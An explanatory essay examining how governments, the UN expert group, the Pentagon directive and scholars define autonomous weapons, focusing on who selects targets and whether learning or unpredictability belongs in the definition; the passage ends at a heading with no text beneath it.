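# What makes a weapon fully autonomous: target selection, learned beliefs and values, and unpredictability

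## What does "autonomous" mean when it is said of a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system, as governments now generally use the term, is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers have argued about such weapons since the 2000s, often calling them "killer robots", and they still disagree about what "autonomous" means.

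Some of the disagreement over what "autonomous" means predates autonomous weapons. An engineer may call a missile autonomous because it steers itself after launch, while a philosopher who calls a person autonomous means that the person governs his or her own life. In *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov*, Koniar (2024) distinguishes the engineering sense, a capacity that an observer can measure, from the sense in Western philosophy, which has tied autonomy to human beings as moral and rational creatures.

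Leveringhaus (2013), in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*, calls the engineer's idea *operational autonomy*. A machine has it when it can carry out a particular task without an operator's help, whoever set the task. The philosopher's idea, *self-government*, means acting on ends (what an agent acts for, as opposed to the means it uses) that are one's own and in some sense chosen. Wheeler makes nearly the same distinction in *Autonomy*. For Wheeler, a fully autonomous agent arrives at its own plan of life and revises it in response to experience. A system is autonomous in a milder sense if people have handed it control in some domain, and Wheeler puts self-driving cars and autonomous weapons in this second category.

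Everyday official usage is looser than either. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a US project to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Although the new command is named for autonomous warfare, its mission statement uses the term "unmanned capabilities", and a drone is unmanned even if a pilot on the ground flies it and picks every target.

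### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. Writers divide it in different ways, but four steps are enough for most purposes. Detection is a sensor registering that something is there. Identification is classifying it, for example as a truck or an enemy truck. Selection is choosing it, out of everything in view, as the object to attack. Engagement is using force against it.

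A person or a machine may perform any of the four tasks. With a remotely piloted drone, a camera detects the target and a person does nearly everything else. With a homing missile, a person selects the target before launch and the machine only has to reach it. Leveringhaus, who divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, observed in 2013 that missile-defence systems had traditionally gathered information and acted by themselves but left the analysis and the decision to people. Operational autonomy is therefore specific to a task, so a weapon can be autonomous in navigation but not in targeting.

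The argument over autonomous weapons is mostly about selecting and engaging targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the critical functions. According to the Danish Institute for International Studies brief *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, several speakers at the first formal UN meeting on these weapons, in 2017, warned against treating autonomy as a property of a whole system when it varies from function to function.

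### Four classes of weapon

An automatic weapon system reacts in a fixed way to a preset trigger. The standard example is the contact mine, which explodes when something presses on it hard enough and cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Because no operator takes part, Leveringhaus grants that a landmine could count as an operationally autonomous weapon. He suggests that newer weapons differ because they take in and analyse information about their surroundings, whereas the mine is only a mechanical device. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons excludes mines, according to the summary at GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards.

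A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. People in the field call this having a "human in the loop", where the loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In Koniar's account, the weapon fires only if the operator picks the target or actively approves one that the software has proposed.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, it fires. Koniar notes that the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles, has four modes, in one of which it selects and attacks targets with no action by the operator. A missile closing on a ship may leave the crew only seconds, too little time to approve each shot. An earlier version of the Department of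 Defense directive allowed US forces to use such weapons to defend manned bases and vessels against sudden or massed attack, as long as the weapons did not select human beings as targets.

The fourth class is the fully autonomous weapon in the narrow sense, with the human "out of the loop", meaning that nobody supervises it or nobody could intervene if something went wrong. It is doubtful whether this deserves its own class. The Pentagon definition reproduced in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* also counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. Koniar sees why, since both kinds select and attack targets by themselves, and adds that a supervised weapon becomes fully autonomous as soon as its operator is killed. Still, the two kinds obviously differ, because the operator of a supervised weapon can intervene, even though the weapon doesn't need them to act.

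The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission on their own, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor. But its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, which made the drones semi-autonomous in use. Such rules can change faster than equipment. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes an expected shift from systems in which a human starts each action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or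 strike targets autonomously.

### Three questions behind one word

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how little people intervene in what it does, how complex its decision-making is, or whose ends it serves. The four classes are based mostly on the level of human intervention, and to a small extent on complexity, in order to exclude the mine.

Koniar divides the published definitions between the first two questions. The US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross all define autonomy as a relation between human and machine. They look at what the operator does, not at how the machine works internally. Koniar credits these definitions with providing a vocabulary that people without technical training can share. But they are so broad that they put a ship's gun that has been in service for years in the same category as an imagined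 machine with near-human understanding.

The other approach defines autonomy by how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is. Its defenders usually sort machines into levels of increasing sophistication. Automatic devices respond to a trigger, automated systems follow fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict their outputs, and autonomous systems choose among courses of action under broader guidance. The boundaries between these levels are hard to draw. Koniar reports a remark by Paul Scharre, an American writer on military technology, that people call a new machine autonomous until they understand how it works, and then call it automated.

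Koniar concludes that neither approach, as it stands, can serve as a basis for regulation. That seems too harsh on the first approach. Its breadth would make it unusable only if lawmakers had to treat every weapon in the category alike, and a treaty could permit some autonomous weapons and ban others. DIIS disagreed with Koniar on practical grounds, because a definition based on target selection and firing covers weapons that already exist.

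Independence from people and complexity of decision-making also vary separately. A weapon could carry the best image-recognition software in the world and never fire without a person's approval. Conversely, a few lines of code can run on the internet for a long time with hardly any attention from their owner, as Adam Elkus points out in *Secret Agent Man*, published by War on the Rocks. He argues that how often people step in is no measure of a program's intelligence, and complains that the word "autonomous" has come to cover everything from a thermostat to an advanced mobile robot.

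Autonomy can also concern whose ends a weapon serves. Leveringhaus says that armies choose targets for their soldiers, and that people will likewise program robots to attack particular targets. This is a fair description of how armies work, but it leaves open whether a machine could have ends of its own, which is what the philosopher Robert Sparrow had in mind when he wrote about fully autonomous weapons in 2007.

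More complexity might not settle that either. Wheeler discusses a proposal by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, to measure a machine's autonomy by how far its own experience has shaped its behaviour, how far its inner mechanisms arose without outside design, and how far it can reflect on and modify those mechanisms. Wheeler finds these measures useful but thinks they leave out the ability to arrive at a life-plan of one's own.

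### A drone that hunts radar

One example can illustrate all three questions. Suppose an army wants to destroy the vehicles whose radars guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. A crew launches an armed drone to search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area of countryside for two hours. The drone has a receiver for radar signals and a list of the signals that enemy radars emit. When a signal matches the list, the drone follows it to its source and explodes there. If nothing matches, it flies home. The crew does not know at launch which vehicle the drone will hit, or whether it will hit one.

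Real weapons come close to this. Just Security notes that from the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters. Radar is a convenient target because, as Leveringhaus points out, some military targets, unlike human beings, have a fairly unambiguous signature.

People do nothing after the drone described here is launched. It makes decisions by looking up a signal in a list, and the army sets its goals. It is an autonomous weapon system in the usual official sense, even though it has little intelligence.

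One way to classify a weapon's autonomy is by how humans can intervene in its attacks. If the crew picks out one vehicle from a reconnaissance photograph and a drone can attack only that vehicle, the drone is semi-autonomous. Koniar also counts it as semi-autonomous if it finds a vehicle by itself, sends back a picture and circles until someone approves the attack. If the software attacks after thirty seconds unless someone cancels, the drone is operator-supervised. If the enemy then jams the radio link, nobody can cancel the attack, and the drone becomes fully autonomous with no change to its software, unless its designers made it turn back when it loses contact.

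A drone's decision-making can become more or less complex while the crew's part stays the same: they launch it and then wait. Engineers might replace the list with a neural network, a program that has learned from examples, so that the drone can recognise a radar vehicle from camera images even when the radar is off. They might also have the drone estimate how likely each identification is to be right, weigh that against the remaining fuel, and adjust its search after every flight. Or they might simplify it so that it dives at the first strong signal of any kind, something like a flying mine.

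If an enemy hacker replaces the drone's stored list with one containing the army's own radars, the drone will serve the enemy's ends instead of the army's. It will operate just as independently and use the same simple matching as before, so the change brings it no closer to having ends of its own.

The drone would be no closer to self-government if its software passed over a radar vehicle to strike a command truck, having calculated that this would silence more radars. It would still be choosing a means to an end that people had set. To govern itself, the drone would have to do something like abandon the hunt because it had come to care about the people in the vehicles, and the caring would have to be its own, not just a fault or an instruction. It is far from clear what would count as evidence of that.

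### Why the definition matters

The definition of autonomy determines which weapons a ban would cover. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention would include the Phalanx, when it operates on its own, and the radar-hunting drone, but a ban on only machines that understand a commander's intent would include neither. DIIS reported that disagreement over how to define autonomy took up most of the 2017 UN meeting. There is still no ban. In November 2026, states agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

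The meaning of these words also matters in contracts. The AI company Anthropic refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely", saying that today's systems are not reliable enough. A drone with a supervisor at the cancel button arguably falls outside that description. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reported. A judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation the month before.

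OpenAI accepted a different clause, which bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control (*Our agreement with the Department of War*). How much the clause forbids depends on what those rules require, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop.

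The definition also bears on who is responsible for a death. If the drone mistook an airfield's weather radar for a military one and killed a technician, Leveringhaus would ask whether the people involved were right to use it for that task in that place, since nobody could sensibly praise or blame the drone. Wheeler records the common worry that such weapons make it harder to hold military personnel morally or legally responsible. This worry arises even when a machine has only operational autonomy. If the drone governed itself, the crew could also say in their defence that the choice of target was never theirs.

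## When does a weapon, and not its operator, select the target?

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon use the verbs "select" and "engage". The best-known definition is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the 2023 version, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change did not reclassify any weapon.

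Weapons of every class can steer, track and strike by themselves, but the classes differ in who selects the target. A "fire and forget" missile steers, tracks and strikes without help after launch, yet the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists it as semi-autonomous because a person identified its target. The weapon's shape doesn't determine its class, and the edition of the directive that Scharre (2023) annotated covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection".

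The two main definitions overlap, because a weapon is classed as autonomous by what it can do but as semi-autonomous by what someone intends it to do. Anduril's Altius drone meets both, since it can run a whole mission alone but its operators reportedly approve every attack. Just Security avoids this overlap by counting a weapon as autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select targets. That reading is sensible, but it makes a weapon's class depend on its orders as well as its hardware.

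US policy does not forbid any of these classes. But senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review because of an urgent military need.

### What "select" leaves open

Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of war, has objected that the definition leaves "select" unclear. Suppose a drone's sensor picks an object out of the background, its software classifies the object as a tank, and the drone then commits to that tank rather than the one beside it. Any of these steps might count as selecting, and so might the work of the engineer who wrote the description of a tank months earlier.

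Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that there is still no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. In ordinary English, to select is to choose among alternatives, but in NATO's targeting doctrine it is a long process that many people share. Political leaders approve the sets of targets that planners may consider. Analysts locate and describe candidates, reviewers check that each one is a lawful target, and a commander ranks and approves those that remain. The unit about to strike must then confirm that what it has found is the approved target. Each step leaves fewer candidates. A weapon that searches for a certain type of vehicle joins this process near the end, when people have already done most of the narrowing.

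If "selection" covers the whole process, no weapon in service selects its targets entirely by itself, because people chose the category of target. If it covers only the last part, finding a particular member of that category, the machine does all the selecting, but only because the definition excludes the human contribution. Sari prefers the broad sense and suggests that lawyers ask which parts of selection people perform before activation and which they leave to the machine.

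That is good advice for a lawyer working out who must check what. A narrower test is usually enough to classify a weapon under the directive: whether the target is still undetermined after people activate the weapon, and whether the machine then determines it by sorting what it senses. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates leaves nothing undetermined. The crew of the radar-hunting drone has fixed the signals, but the drone determines which radar it hits. A contact mine's victim is also undetermined, but Sari doesn't regard the mine as selecting, since it typically applies no criteria and compares no candidates. A mine that only a heavy vehicle can set off fits this distinction slightly less well.

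### A tank formation that scatters

A person can select a "specific target group" without picking out each object in it, which makes it harder to tell whether the person or the weapon selected the target. The Pentagon explains the phrase as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of aircraft, a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships. Just Security infers from the repeated "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but the Pentagon has not said how narrowly a group must be defined.

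Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in 2026, tests the phrase with an example. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan is unsure whether the swarm is allowed to search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and says such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment that began with the choice of the formation.

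Suppose the brigade sends the swarm to attack ten tanks in a column on a road. If the tanks are still there when the swarm arrives, the drones may divide them up and decide which to hit first, but they do not select targets in the directive's sense, because the brigade chose all ten. The same is true if the tanks have scattered but a reconnaissance aircraft has kept each one in view and sends the drones the tanks' positions, because the drones are still attacking the tanks the brigade chose.

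The drone begins to select when nobody has kept track of the tanks and it accepts one as its target because it looks like a tank. Nothing then connects the tank under the trees with the ten that the brigade saw, and the drone would also accept a tank from another unit, parked in the same wood for repairs. As a rough test, a weapon is selecting if it would attack an object added to the scene that fits the description but that nobody chose.

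A boundary around the search area doesn't change the answer by itself, because it limits the candidates without choosing among them. It does help if the brigade has good reason to believe that nothing else inside the boundary fits the description. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, and according to a US paper that Sari quotes, operators generally fire them when they expect the missile to find the intended target. Sari adds that if the operator widens the settings so that the missile may attack any member of a class within a search area, the missile starts to become an autonomous weapon. So whether the operator selects the target depends partly on how much the operator knows, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Information that is twenty minutes old may be good enough when a column is on an open road, but it is much less reliable once the column has broken up near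 a busy front line.

Better software could in principle keep the swarm semi-autonomous by recognising each of the ten tanks from its damage or markings. If a drone then hit the wrong tank, it would have mistaken one tank for another, as a homing missile might. But tanks of the same model look much alike, and a drone that cannot tell them apart is working from a general description, even if its makers call it semi-autonomous.

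In the example, the enemy drivers turned a semi-autonomous attack into an autonomous one by leaving the road, without any change to the drones' software. The brigade could guard against this by having the drones turn back or ask for instructions once they lose the formation. The directive's testing rules similarly require a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack consistently with the commander's intentions. Applying that rule would still require knowing whether the commander meant *those* tanks or any tanks in the area.

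At the UN talks, the United States (2020) asked whether worries about autonomy concern the type of weapon or the way people use it, and gave the example of a missile that can select and engage tanks. Tan's swarm suggests that how people use a weapon matters more, at least for classifying it.

The same moment also matters under the law of war, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object, not to its category. An operator can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The brigade checked the column before launch, but nobody has checked the shape under the trees. If it turns out to be a farmer's tractor, Tan's question about the commander's responsibility has no clear answer.

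### The quarrel over "identify"

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They assigned the work to a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). At its first session, the United States argued in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) that the group did not need a working definition and should list characteristics instead.

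The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 it took "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. According to Sari, Britain used the word more narrowly in 2018, holding that a gun such as the Phalanx detects targets but cannot select them by its own reasoning.

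Over the next few years the experts kept changing the verbs and the words that joined them. Their first agreed conclusion, in 2019, referred to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target". The "or" meant that a weapon could qualify by performing only one of the three functions. A draft of November 2024 used the wording "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, shortened this to "select and engage", on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it.

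Several delegations were content with that, but others wanted "identify" back. In *Make It or Break It*, Varella (2025) describes how delegations at the September 2025 session discovered that they meant different things by the word. Some meant recognizing an object that matches a stored target profile, which is a description of what the weapon may attack. Others seemed to mean writing the profile. On the second reading, a weapon would count as autonomous only if it decided for itself what kind of thing to attack. The ICRC warned that this would exclude many autonomous weapons, which cannot do so.

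Adding a verb to the definition can also narrow the category. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets, a state can keep it outside the definition by giving a person any one of the three tasks. Sari records the fear that an official who merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals would be enough to exclude it. States on the other side worried that a loose definition would cover homing missiles that they already use lawfully.

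As a compromise, the ICRC proposed that the text include "identify" but explain it as scanning the surroundings and matching a person or object against a profile set in advance. France objected that the group was about to repeat its failed, decade-long attempt to define "lethality".

The chair's next draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, restored the verb and left out the explanation. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of at least one weapon with technological components, working as a unit, that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. Three subparagraphs follow:

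- A: a weapon is not excluded because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.
- B: nor is it excluded because people can use it without loss of life, for example to damage objects or cause injury.
- C: states may still modify the characterisation later or exclude certain types of system.

Subparagraph A provided most of what the missing explanation would have covered. If people may set the parameters, then a machine does not have to invent them to identify a target.

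### Paragraph 25

Some delegations thought subparagraph A now covered too much, because a homing missile also has parameters that people set. Sari traces the revisions to fix this through the spring of 2026. By June the subparagraph had two sentences. Under the first, a weapon still fits the characterisation even if people have determined "a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. Under the second, it does not fit if those who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

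The second sentence could have left the first with no effect, because "all the tanks in this valley" is also a group of targets. Before the final session, the chair suggested adding "specific" before "group of targets" as well. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation replied that this might make the text more precise.

The characterisation became paragraph 25 of the group's final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026. The text that the chair showed on screen a few hours earlier describes the weapon as one that "is capable of" the three functions, and applies the exception to a "specific group of targets". The chair then stated how the group understood both phrases, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

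The chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, so the rule depends on what the system can do. The group considered proposals based on the purpose of the system's design or its primary function, but did not adopt them. This rule is firmer than the Pentagon's, which mixes capability and intention. A manufacturer could not escape it by describing a weapon as mainly a reconnaissance drone.

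The chair explains that a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A weapon remains covered if it is given a category and itself determines which objects in that category to attack. The chair's example is almost the same as Tan's. A swarm sent against ten tanks on a road falls under the exception, but a swarm told to find tanks in a wood does not. The chair's explanation does not settle how far a formation can disperse before it stops being the one that the personnel determined.

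The capability rule, which is about the machine, is also in slight tension with the exception, which is about a particular attack. The natural reading is that an Altius falls outside the characterisation for any mission in which its operator approves each target, and falls within it again when the operator lets it choose. If so, paragraph 25 and the Pentagon's directive lead to the same result in most cases.

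In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft characterisation in paragraph 25 workable and principled and urged states not to narrow it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening other parts of the report, whose final version lost its references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Italy's disarmament delegation (2026) announced that all 128 parties to the convention had accepted the final version. Their agreement committed them to little, since the chair called paragraph 25 a working characterisation. Turkey put on record that it regarded the paragraph as merely descriptive and the whole set of elements as creating no new legal obligations.

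### What the November conference decided

The report then went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop".

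The conference did not open treaty negotiations, although a majority wanted them. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them parties to the convention. But the parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

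There is an agreed characterisation, but no dedicated law uses it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. That law constrains attacks whether or not anyone calls the weapon autonomous, so the definition matters somewhat less until states adopt a new protocol.

### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

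*Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argues that it is a mistake to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, as the definitions so far invite people to do. The important decisions are, in its view, moving into the software that commands drones. This software combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when and what to strike. The paper would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", inside a munition or running as the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

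Suppose a command program receives reports from a hundred sensors, picks forty vehicles and sends one drone to each. Under the present directive, these drones are not semi-autonomous, because no person selected their targets. Someone who examined a single drone might miss this, since it only flies to the target it receives. The whole arrangement can be called an autonomous weapon only if the program counts as part of the weapon system. The CSIS definition would make the program a weapon system in its own right, so the Pentagon's reviews would apply to it directly.

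The UN wording refers to a *combination* of weapons and technological components, which Sari takes to mean that the functions may be spread over several parts. A program that picks targets and the drones that strike them could together satisfy paragraph 25, even if neither would alone.

The rest of the CSIS proposal's scope is less clear. Bondar and Mande add that their definition would cover any agent inside the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a much broader category. A program that ranks possible targets for an officer can lead to a kill, even though the officer decides. Sari calls such programs decision-support systems and distinguishes them from autonomous weapons because at least one human decision comes between their output and the use of force. Examples include the Pentagon's Project Maven, which labels objects in video and satellite images for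 analysts, and Israel's Habsora, which cross-checks intelligence to suggest targets. Both fall outside the wording of the CSIS definition, but Bondar and Mande's explanation arguably extends it to them.

The narrower version is better because if every program that contributes to a strike is an autonomous weapon, the definition no longer separates cases in which a person selects the target from those in which a machine does. Target-ranking software may still be worth testing and regulating, especially if officers have only seconds to approve its recommendations, but the Pentagon could do that without calling it a weapon.

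The narrower version might cover few weapons now in service. Bondar and Mande describe a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike as requiring three to six people for a single drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack. They expect software to take over that decision soon.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. Bondar and Mande wrote with this update in mind. Just Security urged the department to use it to explain how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be.

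The speed of the revision worried some in Congress. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary a week after the order. He noted its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new version would prevent attacks on American troops and harm to civilians. He was less concerned with the definitions than with the testing and review that follow from them.

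The order's 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department has published a revised directive. Sari's paper, which dates its latest online checks to 19 August, still quotes the January 2023 text, and the Pentagon definitions discussed here come from that version. Any change should eventually become known, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of making one.

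### How good is the test?

Asking who selects the target is a functional test, which sorts weapons by the tasks they perform without a person. The test is valuable because people can apply it to real weapons. An investigator who has the mission orders and knows what the crew fixed before launch can usually classify an attack without understanding the software. The answer also stays the same when engineers understand the machine well enough that it no longer seems impressive.

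But the test depends on facts that outsiders seldom have. If two identical drones hit identical trucks, one with an operator's approval and the other without it, the wreckage will look the same. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an individual attack. This would be a serious problem for anyone enforcing a treaty, although a definition based on the machine's intelligence would hardly be easier to check from the wreckage.

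The test also does not require intelligence, so even the simple radar-hunting drone passes it. Some governments found this unsatisfactory and reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understand or learn. The official texts treat learning as something to control. The directive requires a system altered by machine learning to be tested again. Under the UN draft of December 2025, states should ensure that weapons cannot significantly modify their own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during an operation.

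The test also does not depend on whose ends the weapon serves. Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets, and the ICRC contested the word "identify" to keep weapons that don't inside the definition. For the Pentagon and the UN group, a machine selects a target when it applies someone else's description to the things it finds. A machine that had formed its own view of what deserved attacking would also pass the test and belong to the same class as the radar-hunting drone.

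## Why have some governments reserved the word for machines that understand or learn?

For most of the 2010s, Britain's definition of an autonomous system would have excluded the radar-hunting drone, and the definitions that France and China gave the UN probably would have too. These governments reserved the word for a machine that understood the purpose of its orders, learned in the field or had no contact with its commanders. They explained some of their reasons openly, but critics pointed out that such a definition also lets a government safely promise never to build autonomous weapons, because nobody knows how to build a machine that meets it.

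### Understanding what the commander wants

In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the UK Ministry of Defence gave officers two definitions to use when discussing drones. An automated system follows pre-defined rules and is therefore predictable. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action, with or without human oversight.

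Intent here means the purpose behind an order. A commander who tells a pilot to destroy the radar at a certain map reference is giving an instruction. If the commander instead states the intent, that transport aircraft must be able to cross a valley safely at dawn, the pilot has to decide whether to destroy the radar, jam it or send the transports another way.

The ministry concluded that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need a human level of situational understanding. No drone in service or in development met that standard. The ministry expected companies to describe drones with very complex control rules as autonomous, but it told officers to keep calling these drones automated as long as someone could show that the drones only followed rules. It classed even an aircraft that flew its whole mission without human intervention as only "fully automated".

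The ministry's stated reason was that autonomous aircraft would have moral, ethical and legal implications that automated ones did not. It also worried about public opinion. In the same chapter, it suggested that staff say "remotely piloted" instead of "unmanned" to journalists, because people might become concerned if they misjudged how much control the crew had.

British diplomats set a slightly stricter requirement at the UN. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions that states and international organisations had put forward since 2012. They quote a 2016 British paper under which a fully autonomous weapon would understand what its commander meant to do "and perhaps more importantly why".

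The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept the 2011 definition and stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The ministry said such weapons did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all".

### Learning, and losing contact

In 2016, France defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that operates without human supervision. It would have "absolutely no link" with the military chain of command, for either communication or control. It would move, adapt to its surroundings, aim and fire without anyone's approval. France added that such weapons did not yet exist.

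France also expected the weapon to teach itself. It reasoned that battlefields, especially cities, are too varied for programmers to foresee every situation, and that it is hard to write an algorithm that complies with the law of war. A weapon that could comply by itself would therefore most likely have to learn. It could then select targets by criteria that no programmer had given it, so France inferred that it would be unpredictable. This argument makes sense for a weapon good enough to obey the law without supervision, but a cruder weapon can fire unsupervised without ever learning anything.

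China told the UN in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons should have at least five characteristics. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, examines what each would exclude:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill. This leaves out weapons with less-than-lethal ammunition and, on Wyatt's reading, those built mainly to destroy vehicles.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control during the entire process of executing a task. China did not explain whether a task is a single shot or a whole mission.
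- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. This leaves out the Phalanx, the ship's gun, because its crew can override it.
- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The law of war already forbids weapons that cannot discriminate.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

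A weapon with all five would be intelligent enough to exceed its designers' expectations, yet it would kill indiscriminately and its owners could not switch it off. Wyatt doubts that any state would deploy something it could not deactivate. In April 2018 China also became the first permanent member of the Security Council to endorse a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, but under its own definition the ban would have restricted it very little. The Chinese army had described such weapons much more broadly in 2011, as ones that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

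NATO set a lower threshold. It defines an autonomous system as one that "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals" within defined parameters, drawing on acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of its situation, whereas an automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. Taddeo and Blanchard object that "desired goals" could mean the goals of an army or goals that the system itself has or acquires. Britain adopted NATO's definition and for a time kept its own as well.

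### Is unpredictability part of the definition?

Britain, France, China and NATO all mentioned behaviour that people might not foresee. Such unpredictability could be part of the definition of an autonomous weapon, or just something that autonomous weapons are likely to have. One way to tell is to imagine a weapon without it and see whether the weapon still counts as autonomous.

Under the British definition, an autonomous aircraft's individual actions "may not be" predictable, but an aircraft that understood its commander so well that the staff could predict its every move would still qualify. The ministry expected the aircraft's overall activity to be predictable even if its individual actions were not. In the example of the valley, the staff could count on the aircraft to make the crossing safe without knowing whether it would bomb the radar or jam it. NATO's phrase, "potentially unpredictable",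 also allows for unpredictability without requiring it. France treated unpredictability as a result of learning, and described learning itself as only "most likely".

China came closest to making unpredictability part of the definition. It listed five characteristics that a weapon must have, and one of them, evolution, includes exceeding human expectations through learning. None of these texts supports calling a weapon autonomous merely because it surprises people.

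### Israel's objection to "deciding"

Israel told the UN in 2018 that people will always be the ones who use weapons, and that machines that create or activate themselves belong in science fiction. It concluded that nobody should describe lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) as deciding anything: "Humans are always those who decide, and LAWS are decided upon."

This view is now widely shared as a position on responsibility. The GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, wrote in its December 2025 draft that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Yet the same draft describes machines as identifying, selecting and engaging targets, so a state can hold people responsible for an attack and still admit that a machine selected the target.

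Israel's position is less convincing as a description of what happens in an attack. The crew of the radar-hunting drone decides to launch it, but doesn't decide whether it hits one vehicle or another two kilometres away. Something settles that after launch, and "decide" is a natural word for what it does, though anyone who thinks deciding requires a mind could say "determine" instead. Israel's position also doesn't help to classify weapons, because it applies equally to a rifle and to a machine that understands its orders.

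### Renouncing weapons that do not exist

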